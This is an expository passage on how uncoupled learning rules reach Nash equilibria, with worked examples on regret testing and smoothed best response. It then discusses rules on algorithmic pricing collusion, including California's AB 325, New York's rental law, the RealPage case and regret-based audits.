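Uncoupled players can also need many rounds to reach a Nash equilibrium, because each knows only their own payoffs and must convey information about them through play. Hart and Mansour show in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* that the number of bits players must exchange, and therefore the number of rounds, can grow exponentially with the number of players. This bound holds for pure and mixed equilibria and does not depend on any assumption about computing. With 20 players and two actions each, one player's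 payoff table has about a million entries, so exponential growth in the number of players is roughly growth in proportion to some power of the table's size. They show in *How Long to Equilibrium?* that correlated equilibria need far less communication.

### Regret testing

In *Regret testing*, Foster and Young (2006) designed a rule for two players who see only their own payoffs and need not know that they have an opponent. Each player has a finite list of mixed strategies, whose probabilities are multiples of $1/h$ for some whole number $h$. Play proceeds in long blocks of rounds, called days.

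1. The player uses the same mix all day. In a few rounds, picked at random, the player ignores it and chooses an action uniformly at random.
2. At the end of the day, the player compares the average payoff from the normal rounds with the average payoff of each action in the random rounds. The difference estimates how much more that action would have earned if played all day.
3. If some action did better by more than a set tolerance, the player draws a new mix, and every mix on the list has a positive chance. Otherwise the player keeps the old one.

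Matching pennies shows how the search proceeds. Suppose a win pays 1 and a loss 0, each player can set the probability of heads in steps of 10%, and the tolerance is 0.05. Suppose too that the days are long enough for the averages to be exact and that random rounds are rare enough to ignore. Of the 121 pairs of mixes, only the one in which both players choose heads half the time passes both tests.

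If the player who wants a match chooses heads 80% of the time and the other player chooses heads 50% of the time, the first player earns 0.5 from any action and keeps the same mix. The other player could earn 0.8 by always choosing tails, so that player redraws. A redraw by one player alone cannot produce the equilibrium here. Both players must fail the test on the same day, and their redraws then produce the equilibrium with probability 1/121. From a random start, the search takes about 232 days on average.

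When days have finite length, a player at equilibrium sometimes fails the test by chance and moves away. Foster and Young show that the probability of this falls exponentially with the length of a day. The number of days needed to find the equilibrium does not grow in the same way, so with long enough days the players spend nearly all their time near equilibrium, though neither ever knows that they have found it.

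They prove that for any $\kappa>0$, with suitable settings, the players' strategies in any sufficiently late round form a $\kappa$-Nash equilibrium with probability at least $1-\kappa$. For any fixed settings, the proof does not cover a narrow set of games in which some player has a strategy that is almost, but not quite, a best response to everything. If the players slowly tighten the settings over time, their strategies converge in probability to the set of Nash equilibria in every two-player game. This means the chance of being more than any given distance from the set goes to zero, though the players may still leave it occasionally.

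The proof uses a very long list of mixes and very long days. With two actions per player and $\kappa=0.1$, the tolerance is 1/4,800, the list has 54,307 mixes, and each day lasts about $6.6\times10^{17}$ rounds. Actual play might need far less, since the bounds have to cover the worst case. But even in steps of 10%, the list grows quickly with the number of actions. A player with 5 actions has 1,001 possible mixes, and a player with 10 has 92,378. Two players with 10 actions each would have to search 8.5 billion pairs.

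Regret testing also does not guarantee low regret. Suppose an opponent infers a player's mix from the first few rounds of each day, then gives the less likely of two actions a payoff of 1 and the other a payoff of 0 for the rest of the day. The player fails the test every day and draws a new mix. If all mixes are equally likely, the player's average payoff is about 1/4 per round, while always playing either one of the actions would have averaged about 1/2.

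### What a little memory can achieve

Players who see each other's actions can find pure equilibria with a simple rule from *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006). After each round, a player keeps the same action if every player repeated their action from the round before and the player's own action was a best response to the others'. Otherwise, the player picks an action uniformly at random.

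Once the players play a pure equilibrium twice in a row, nobody changes their action again. From any other position, they have a positive chance of doing so within three rounds. Play therefore settles on a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in every finite game that has one. Babichenko's result does not rule this out, because these players observe more than their own payoffs.

This rule finds the equilibrium (D, M) of $G_T$ after about 41 rounds on average, whatever the horizon. The row player's test depends only on whether D is better than U, not by how much. Larger games take longer because the players must happen to play the same combination of actions twice in a row. A game with two players, 10 actions each and one pure equilibrium takes around 10,000 rounds, and a game with 10 players who have two actions each takes around a million.

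A rule must remember at least two rounds. Hart and Mas-Colell give a two-player game in which at least one player is best-responding in every cell. If a rule uses only the last round, a player who is best-responding must stay put, because the current cell could be the only pure equilibrium of another game in which that player has the same payoffs. So only one player can move at a time, and play never reaches the equilibrium of the original game.

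For mixed equilibria, there is a distinction between recalling recent rounds and having a memory. A rule with finite recall can use only the last $R$ rounds. It can make the record of play converge to a $\kappa$-Nash equilibrium, but it can't make the strategies in each round converge. By chance, the players will sometimes choose the same combination of actions $R$ times in a row. The same history could come from a different game in which that combination is the equilibrium and a given player has the same payoffs. That player would have to keep mixing in the first game and stop mixing in the second, but the player's payoffs and the last $R$ rounds are the same in both.

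Players with finite memory can search at random for an approximate equilibrium and record when the search is over. They play at random until a block of $K$ rounds repeats exactly and the action frequencies in the block pass every player's test. From then on, each player uses their own frequencies from that block as a mixed strategy. The strategies converge almost surely to a $\kappa$-Nash equilibrium. But even with two players and two actions each, the chance that 10 random rounds repeat the previous 10 is only about one in a million.

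Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that exhaustive experimentation is a key part of learning rules that reach Nash equilibrium. In Jordan's three-player game, even requiring players never to play the currently worse action leads to cycling.

### Convergence to a single equilibrium

Germano and Lugosi (2007), in *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing*, extended regret testing to any number of players. In their version, a player occasionally redraws even after passing the test, so the search can't get stuck. With fixed settings, the record of play converges almost surely to an average of $\kappa$-Nash equilibria, which may not itself be an equilibrium. If the players spend half their time at each of two pure equilibria, their record matches that of the coin toss discussed earlier, which is not even an IVFE.

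Germano and Lugosi make play settle at one equilibrium by tightening the settings in stages. After each stage, a player searches only close to the current mix, unless the regret is large enough that the player searches the whole list again. The strategies then converge almost surely to a single Nash equilibrium in almost every game. The exceptions are games whose payoffs satisfy some exact and unusual relation, such as certain ties. In these games, each player can start by adding a small random number to each of their own payoffs. The altered game is almost surely not an exception, and its equilibria are $\kappa$-Nash equilibria of the original. A version that uses only a player's own payoffs also works.

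The players need some coordination, since they must use the same settings and start each block of rounds together. The time required also grows at least exponentially with the number of players and actions. Germano and Lugosi note that players can reach approximate correlated equilibria much faster.

In more recent work, the search influences which equilibrium the players find. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) gives a rule in which each player holds a belief about the others' strategies, plays close to a best response to it, and occasionally tests it against what the others did. A player draws a new belief if the current one fails the test, and may also draw one if it passes, with a higher probability when the player's expected payoff is low. As the probability of drawing again after a pass becomes very small, players in any finite game spend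 most of their time at approximate equilibria. If all players respond to low payoffs in the same way, they favor the equilibria where the worst-off player does best, because the least satisfied player is the most likely to upset an equilibrium.

### Why the theorem about smooth learners does not apply

Regret testing is one of the guess-and-verify rules that Hartline and colleagues exclude from the smooth class. In the two-action test, if the gap is smaller than its tolerance, a regret tester with fixed settings keeps its first mix for the whole run. If the gap is larger, it redraws until a mix passes, and the number of days this takes does not grow with the horizon. In both cases, the difference between the two half-sums does not grow in proportion to $T$.

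Ignoring the gap is harmless in $G_T$. If the row player's tolerance is larger than $\varepsilon$, the row player plays the same mix of U and D throughout, and a no-regret column player learns the best response to it. The row player loses at most $\varepsilon$ per round, so the record of play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium. Switching immediately to D would also work.

The search rules would not contradict the theorem even if they were smooth, because their guarantees apply to a fixed game played for unlimited time, while the theorem uses games that depend on the time horizon.

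### Where gradual rules succeed

#### Strict equilibria

For several classes of gradual uncoupled rules, an equilibrium robustly attracts play from all nearby starting points if and only if it is strict. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) summarises these results, which come from Samuelson and Zhang (1992), Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis et al. (2020) and Giannou et al. (2021).

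The two drivers at a junction have a strict equilibrium in which the first goes and the second stops. The first would lose 1 by stopping, and the second would lose 5 by going. If both use multiplicative weights and start close to this equilibrium, each driver's odds of choosing the worse action shrink every round. With weights of $e^{\eta U}$, where $U$ is an action's total past payoff and $\eta=0.01$, the first driver's odds of stopping shrink by about 1% per round and the second driver's odds of going by about 5%.

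This convergence is only local, and the starting point determines which strict equilibrium the players reach. It may also be slow, as it is at (D, M) in $G_T$.

#### First-price auctions

In some games, gradual rules reach equilibrium from much further away. One example is the first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. In the 2022 version of their work on mean-based learners, Deng, Hu and colleagues consider bidders whose values for the item stay the same from round to round. The record of play converges to a Nash equilibrium if at least two of these bidders tie for the highest value.

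The proof eliminates low bids one at a time. Suppose three bidders each value the item at 4, bids are whole numbers, and a random draw breaks ties.

| Both rivals bid | Earnings from the same bid | Earnings from bidding 1 more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0 |

The learners abandon a bid of 0, then 1, then 2, and all end up bidding 3. If only two bidders have the highest value, each earns 1 whether they match the other's bid of 2 or raise it to 3. Both bidding 2 is therefore an equilibrium, as is both bidding 3. Their current strategies may not settle on either, although the record of play still converges. If only one bidder has the highest value, the current strategies and the record can both fail to converge.

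Multiplicative weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader are both smooth and mean-based, so they reach equilibrium in these auctions. According to Hartline and colleagues, Ahunbay and Bichler proved similar results for gradient ascent, and Bichler and colleagues extended the approach in 2024 to other games, including price competition between sellers.

#### Mixed equilibria

No fully mixed equilibrium is strict, because each player is indifferent between the actions in their mix. To determine which mixed equilibria gradual rules can still find, So and Ma look only at the part of each player's payoff that depends on that player's own strategy, since the rest doesn't affect learning. An equilibrium is strategically Pareto optimal if no joint change of strategy would raise this part for everyone.

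In a game with two players and two actions, let $u$ and $v$ be the players' deviations from their equilibrium probabilities. The relevant parts of their payoffs are then $a\,uv$ and $b\,uv$ for some constants $a$ and $b$. Small gradient steps move the players roughly according to

$$\dot u = a\,v, \qquad \dot v = b\,u ,$$

and the eigenvalues of this system are $\pm\sqrt{ab}$. For the two drivers, $a=b=-6$. Both gain if one goes more often and the other less often, and one eigenvalue is positive, so learners leave the mixed equilibrium. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, $a=4$ and $b=-4$. One player's gain is the other's loss, and play circles the equilibrium without moving away or closing in.

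A rule called smoothed best response can turn the circle into an inward spiral. In each round, a player moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way from the current mix towards a softened best response, which gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\text{payoff}/\lambda}$. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, each round multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by

$$(1-\eta)^2 + \left(\frac{\eta}{\lambda}\right)^2 .$$

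With $\lambda=0.1$, this factor is 0.990 for $\eta=0.01$ and play converges, but for $\eta=0.03$ it is 1.031 and play spirals outwards. A smaller $\lambda$ brings the softened response closer to an exact one but requires a smaller $\eta$ for play to converge. If both players instead win when the coins match, a joint deviation towards heads grows by a factor of $1-\eta+\eta/\lambda$ per round. This exceeds 1 for any $\lambda$ below 1, so no learning rate makes the even mix stable.

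So and Ma prove general versions of these facts for any number of players. They define a condition on the derivatives of the payoffs, called local uniform stability, and show that a mixed equilibrium satisfying it is strategically Pareto optimal in its neighborhood. Smoothed best response with suitable settings, started near such an equilibrium, approaches it with an error of order $1/\sqrt T$. If a weaker form of the condition fails at the equilibrium itself, some rules of this type cannot get closer to it than a certain distance, whatever the learning rate.

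This is consistent with Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility result. Their proof assumes a process that stops exactly at the equilibrium of every nearby game, but smoothed best response usually stops a small distance from it.

Pareto optimality alone does not make an equilibrium learnable. In Jordan's game, the relevant part of player $i$'s payoff is $-2u_iu_{i+1}$, where $u_i$ is player $i$'s deviation from 1/2 and $u_4$ means $u_1$. The three parts cannot all be positive, because that would require each pair of deviations to have opposite signs, which is impossible for three numbers. The equilibrium is therefore strategically Pareto optimal, but smoothed best response with $\lambda$ below 1/4 moves away from it at any learning rate.

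The table compares the main rules. The first five use random search, and the last three adjust gradually.

| Rule | What players observe | Convergence | Cost or restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret testing, Foster and Young | Own payoffs | Two-player games: close to equilibrium in any late round with high probability | Number of mixes to search grows exponentially with the number of actions |
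| Two-round recall, Hart and Mas-Colell | Everyone's actions | Almost surely to a pure equilibrium, if one exists | Time can grow exponentially with the number of players |
| Finite memory, Hart and Mas-Colell | Everyone's actions | Almost surely to an approximate equilibrium | A long random block must repeat exactly |
| Staged regret testing, Germano and Lugosi | Own payoffs | Almost surely to one equilibrium in almost every game | At least exponential in players and actions; shared settings |
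| Episodic hypothesis testing, Yang and Wu | Everyone's actions | Near selected equilibria most of the time | Long test periods and rare exploration |
| Multiplicative weights near a strict equilibrium | Payoffs of all own actions | Current strategies converge | Nearby start; slow if the payoff gap is small |
| Mean-based rules in first-price auctions | Payoffs of all own actions | Record converges | At least two bidders must share the highest value |
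| Smoothed best response, So and Ma | Others' current strategies | Current strategies approach a locally uniformly stable mixed equilibrium, with error of order $1/\sqrt T$ | Nearby start and a small learning rate |

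## What does the result imply for rules on pricing algorithms?

Hartline and colleagues conclude from their theorem that regulators should not try to suppress every implicit exchange of information between pricing algorithms. The theorem is a good argument against a rule that broad. But the laws and the court case they criticise are narrower. These mostly concern software through which competitors pool their data, and the learners in the theorem share no data.

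### The argument against banning implicit information

Algorithmic collusion means that sellers' pricing algorithms reach prices above the competitive level without any agreement between the sellers. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues observed this with Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error. Their algorithms could respond to past prices and learned to keep prices high through reward and punishment, without being programmed to. Antitrust law in many countries prohibits only explicit agreements, so it does not cover this behavior.

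A regulator might respond by banning implicit communication too. Hartline and colleagues argue that this would also affect algorithms that compete properly. They call learning with no swap regret "rationalizable". In their games, a rationalizable learner that faces a smooth learner cannot avoid generating valuable information, meaning a correlation between the players' actions from which the rationalizable learner profits.

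A small hypothetical market shows what a literal ban would do. Sellers A and B have no costs and charge prices $p_A$ and $p_B$. A sells $10-2p_A+p_B$ units and B sells $10-2p_B+p_A$, so B's most profitable price is $(10+p_A)/4$. Suppose A charges 6 for the first half of the run and 2 for the second, and B's algorithm responds by cutting its price from 4 to 3. The last row of the table shows this case.

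| Prices | B earns per round | Best fixed price earns | B's swap regret | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 3.33 (Nash equilibrium) | 22.2 | 22.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both charge 5 (highest joint profit) | 25 | 28.1 | 3.1 | 0 |
| A charges 6, then 2; B charges 4, then 3 | 25 | 24.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

By following A's price cut, B earns 0.5 more than it could have earned at any fixed price. A ban on valuable information would stop B from competing in this way, so B would have to ignore the cut, for instance by charging 3.5 throughout. The ban would not apply to two sellers who behave like a cartel by both charging 5, because their prices never change and so carry no information.

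### What the rules cover

Hartline and colleagues overstate the scope of four efforts to restrict pricing algorithms. They describe California's AB 325, New York's S7882 and the Justice Department's case against the software company RealPage as attempts to ban the algorithms completely, and the federal bill S.232 as a ban on all communication channels between them.

The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) defines a common pricing algorithm as one that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence prices or other commercial terms. It prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing someone else into adopting its recommendations, but it does not ban these algorithms outright. It also makes antitrust suits easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action.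 An earlier draft would have prohibited algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, but legislators dropped that part, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard, Creates Uncertainty on Coercive Uses* (2025). The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026).

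New York's law goes further but covers only rental housing. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) applies to software that performs a "coordinating function", which has three parts:

1. It collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords under separate ownership.
2. It processes this information by computer.
3. It recommends rents, occupancy levels or other lease terms.

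Nobody may knowingly or recklessly help landlords agree not to compete, including by running such software for them. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on the software's recommendations also counts as having made an unlawful agreement. The second provision comes closest to a ban, because a landlord can break it without making any other agreement.

New York's law against algorithmic rent-setting tools took effect on December 15, 2025 (Dolgetta, 2025, *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools*). On September 29, 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked the provision about landlords who follow recommendations. The judge treated the recommendations as commercial speech and found that the provision probably restricts that speech too much, but called the decision a "close call" (Devlin, 2026, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*). New York has asked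 the court to reconsider, and RealPage has urged the court to stand by its ruling (Law360, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*).

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in 2024, alleging that it helped landlords fix rents by sharing pricing information. On November 24, 2025, the two sides proposed a settlement that lets RealPage keep selling the software. Under its terms, RealPage must stop using competitors' nonpublic information to set rents, stop training its models on active lease data, and not use geographic models narrower than a state, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025). It pays no financial penalty, but it accepts a monitor for three years, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025). The settlement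 also aims to deter landlords from exchanging sensitive data in other ways, such as at meetings about the software, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

Other cases against RealPage have continued separately. A group of states says the federal settlement does not end their claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In October 2026, a court approved settlements worth nearly \$360 million for renters who had sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

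The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, S.232, was introduced in the Senate on January 23, 2025, and went to the Judiciary Committee. As introduced, it targets pricing algorithms that use or were trained on competitors' nonpublic data. Hartline and colleagues still listed it as a proposal in July 2026.

### How far the theorem applies

Much of the disagreement depends on what it means for sellers to be independent. The Justice Department wrote of the RealPage settlement that "Competing companies must make independent pricing decisions". It was concerned that companies shared sensitive information and aligned their prices through common software. In statistics, independence means that one seller's prices are uncorrelated with the other's. Seller B, who follows A's price cut, sets prices independently in the Justice Department's sense but not in the statistical sense.

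The learners in the theorem also meet the first requirement. Each responds to its own payoffs and has no information about the other's data or algorithm. A limit on pooled competitor data would therefore not change how they work. It also could not remove the valuable information they generate, because that information comes from the timing of their own actions.

The theorem assumes full feedback, but a real seller sees only its sales at the price it charged. Competitors' prices can help it estimate what it would have sold at other prices, so a law that stopped sellers from using public prices could make learning harder. New York's law might do this for landlords. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025), it is unclear whether courts will apply the law to programs that use public data. A landlord may still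 use software that relies only on the landlord's own data, as long as nobody shares that data.

Hartline and colleagues anticipate the objection that their game is a worst case and reply that a blanket ban would apply everywhere, including where algorithms must optimise to find competitive outcomes. This is a fair reply to a proposed blanket ban, since one example is enough to show that a good learner can generate valuable information. But the example does not show how often a narrower rule would do harm. The payoffs in $G_T$ depend on the learner and the horizon and do not represent prices or sales, and the proof guarantees only a very small distance from equilibrium.

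In the market of sellers A and B, the effect disappears in the long run if both have no swap regret. Suppose they can charge any price from 0 to 10 in small increments. A price above 5 is never the best response, so the share of rounds in which each seller charges such a price shrinks toward zero. When A charges at most 5, B has no reason to charge more than 3.75, and repeating the argument lowers this limit to 3.44. The same reasoning from below rules out prices under 2.5 and then under 3.125. Both sellers end up within one increment of the Nash equilibrium price of 3.33, and almost no valuable information remains.

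This also limits the case against using Nash equilibrium as a benchmark. Studies of algorithmic collusion usually treat it as the competitive outcome, and Hartline and colleagues take their theorem as evidence against doing so in general. The benchmark still works in markets like this one, and in the auctions and price competition where gradual learners reach it. Where learners may not reach it, it makes more sense to check whether each seller has low swap regret.

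The paper's recommendations overlap with the rules it criticises. It calls for closer scrutiny of shared vendors, common pricing recommendations and data flows that combine competitors' sensitive information, which is roughly what California, New York and the Justice Department have targeted. The economist Joseph Harrington, whom the paper cites, objects to these remedies more directly and argued in 2026 that restricting data sharing is not the solution.

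### An audit based on regret

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), by Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang, also proposes letting regulators judge algorithms by their results. Its statistical audit uses only the data an algorithm collects while it is in use. The audit estimates calibrated regret, a form of swap regret in which the actions are prices, and a seller passes if the estimate is low enough.

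In the table above, the seller who follows a price cut would pass with a regret of 0, while a seller in the cartel would fail with a regret of 3.1. To calculate regret, the auditor needs evidence of what other prices would have earned. Suppose B usually charges 5 but tries 3.75 in a random 1% of rounds. B earns 28.1 per round at the lower price and 25 at the higher one, so its regret for charging 5 is the difference, 3.1.

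The 2024 version of the test required an algorithm to give every possible price some chance of being chosen. Hartline, Wang and Zhang removed this requirement in 2025 by testing pessimistic calibrated regret, the highest regret consistent with the data. A seller who never tries a lower price therefore cannot pass the test just because nobody knows what that price would have earned.

A seller who passes has responded almost as profitably as possible to the conditions it faced, including its competitors' prices. A seller can pass even when prices are high. If A always charges 6, for example, B can pass by charging 4, which is above the equilibrium price. Passing also doesn't show that the sellers never shared data.

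The audit's result also depends on the seller's costs, which the auditor may not know. If B claims that each unit costs 2.5, then 5 appears to be its most profitable price when A also charges 5, and a member of the cartel would pass. The 2025 paper recognises that sellers could overstate their costs to pass, and suggests that regulators accept only costs that are reasonable for the industry.

A test of external regret would be easier to pass but would miss some ways of raising prices. Hartline and colleagues cite 2025 work by Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and others showing that a seller with a simple fixed strategy can push prices above the Nash level when its competitor guarantees only no external regret. Learners with no swap regret resist this kind of manipulation, and Hartline connects this to the case for regulating by swap regret.

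A regulator who adopted the audit could not also ban valuable information in every market, because no learner can guarantee both no swap regret and nonnegative external regret against every opponent, as the two-state example showed.

### When learning algorithms collude

Learners with no swap regret do not collude by the audit's definition, and the experiments that find collusion mostly use other algorithms. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning algorithms could respond to past prices. According to Hartline and colleagues, Martino Banchio and others found that Q-learning can also reach supra-competitive outcomes with too little memory to learn rewards and punishments. The cause is statistical error in the algorithm's model of its environment. Yuhong Luo and others reported in 2026 that Q-learning, another standard learning algorithm and large language models can all reach supra-competitive prices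 much faster than in earlier experiments if they start from pre-trained strategies.

Collusion can also follow from the way an algorithm explores. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) study firms that choose how much to produce, and the market price depends on their total output. Each firm can base its output on a limited number of past public signals. The firms learn by a version of the episodic hypothesis testing that Yang and Wu introduced. Even when a firm's belief about the others passes its test, the firm draws a new belief with probability $\xi^{f(V)}$, where $\xi$ is a small number, $V$ is the firm's expected long-run profit and $f$ is an increasing function. With $\xi=0.1$, a firm with $f(V)=1$ tries a new belief 10% of the time, while one with $f(V)=3$ does so 0.1% of the time.

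As under the original rule, the firms come to favor equilibria in which the lowest profit among them is as high as possible. Wang and Wu prove that if firms are patient enough, remember enough and observe the market accurately enough, then suitable settings make every long-run outcome collusive. Even the firm with the lowest profit earns more than it would in the Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to those of a monopoly.

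These firms need only public signals to collude, so a limit on pooling private data would not stop them. A regret test could detect them. When identical firms restrict output almost to the monopoly level, each could earn more in any given round by producing more while the others' output stayed the same, so each has positive swap regret.
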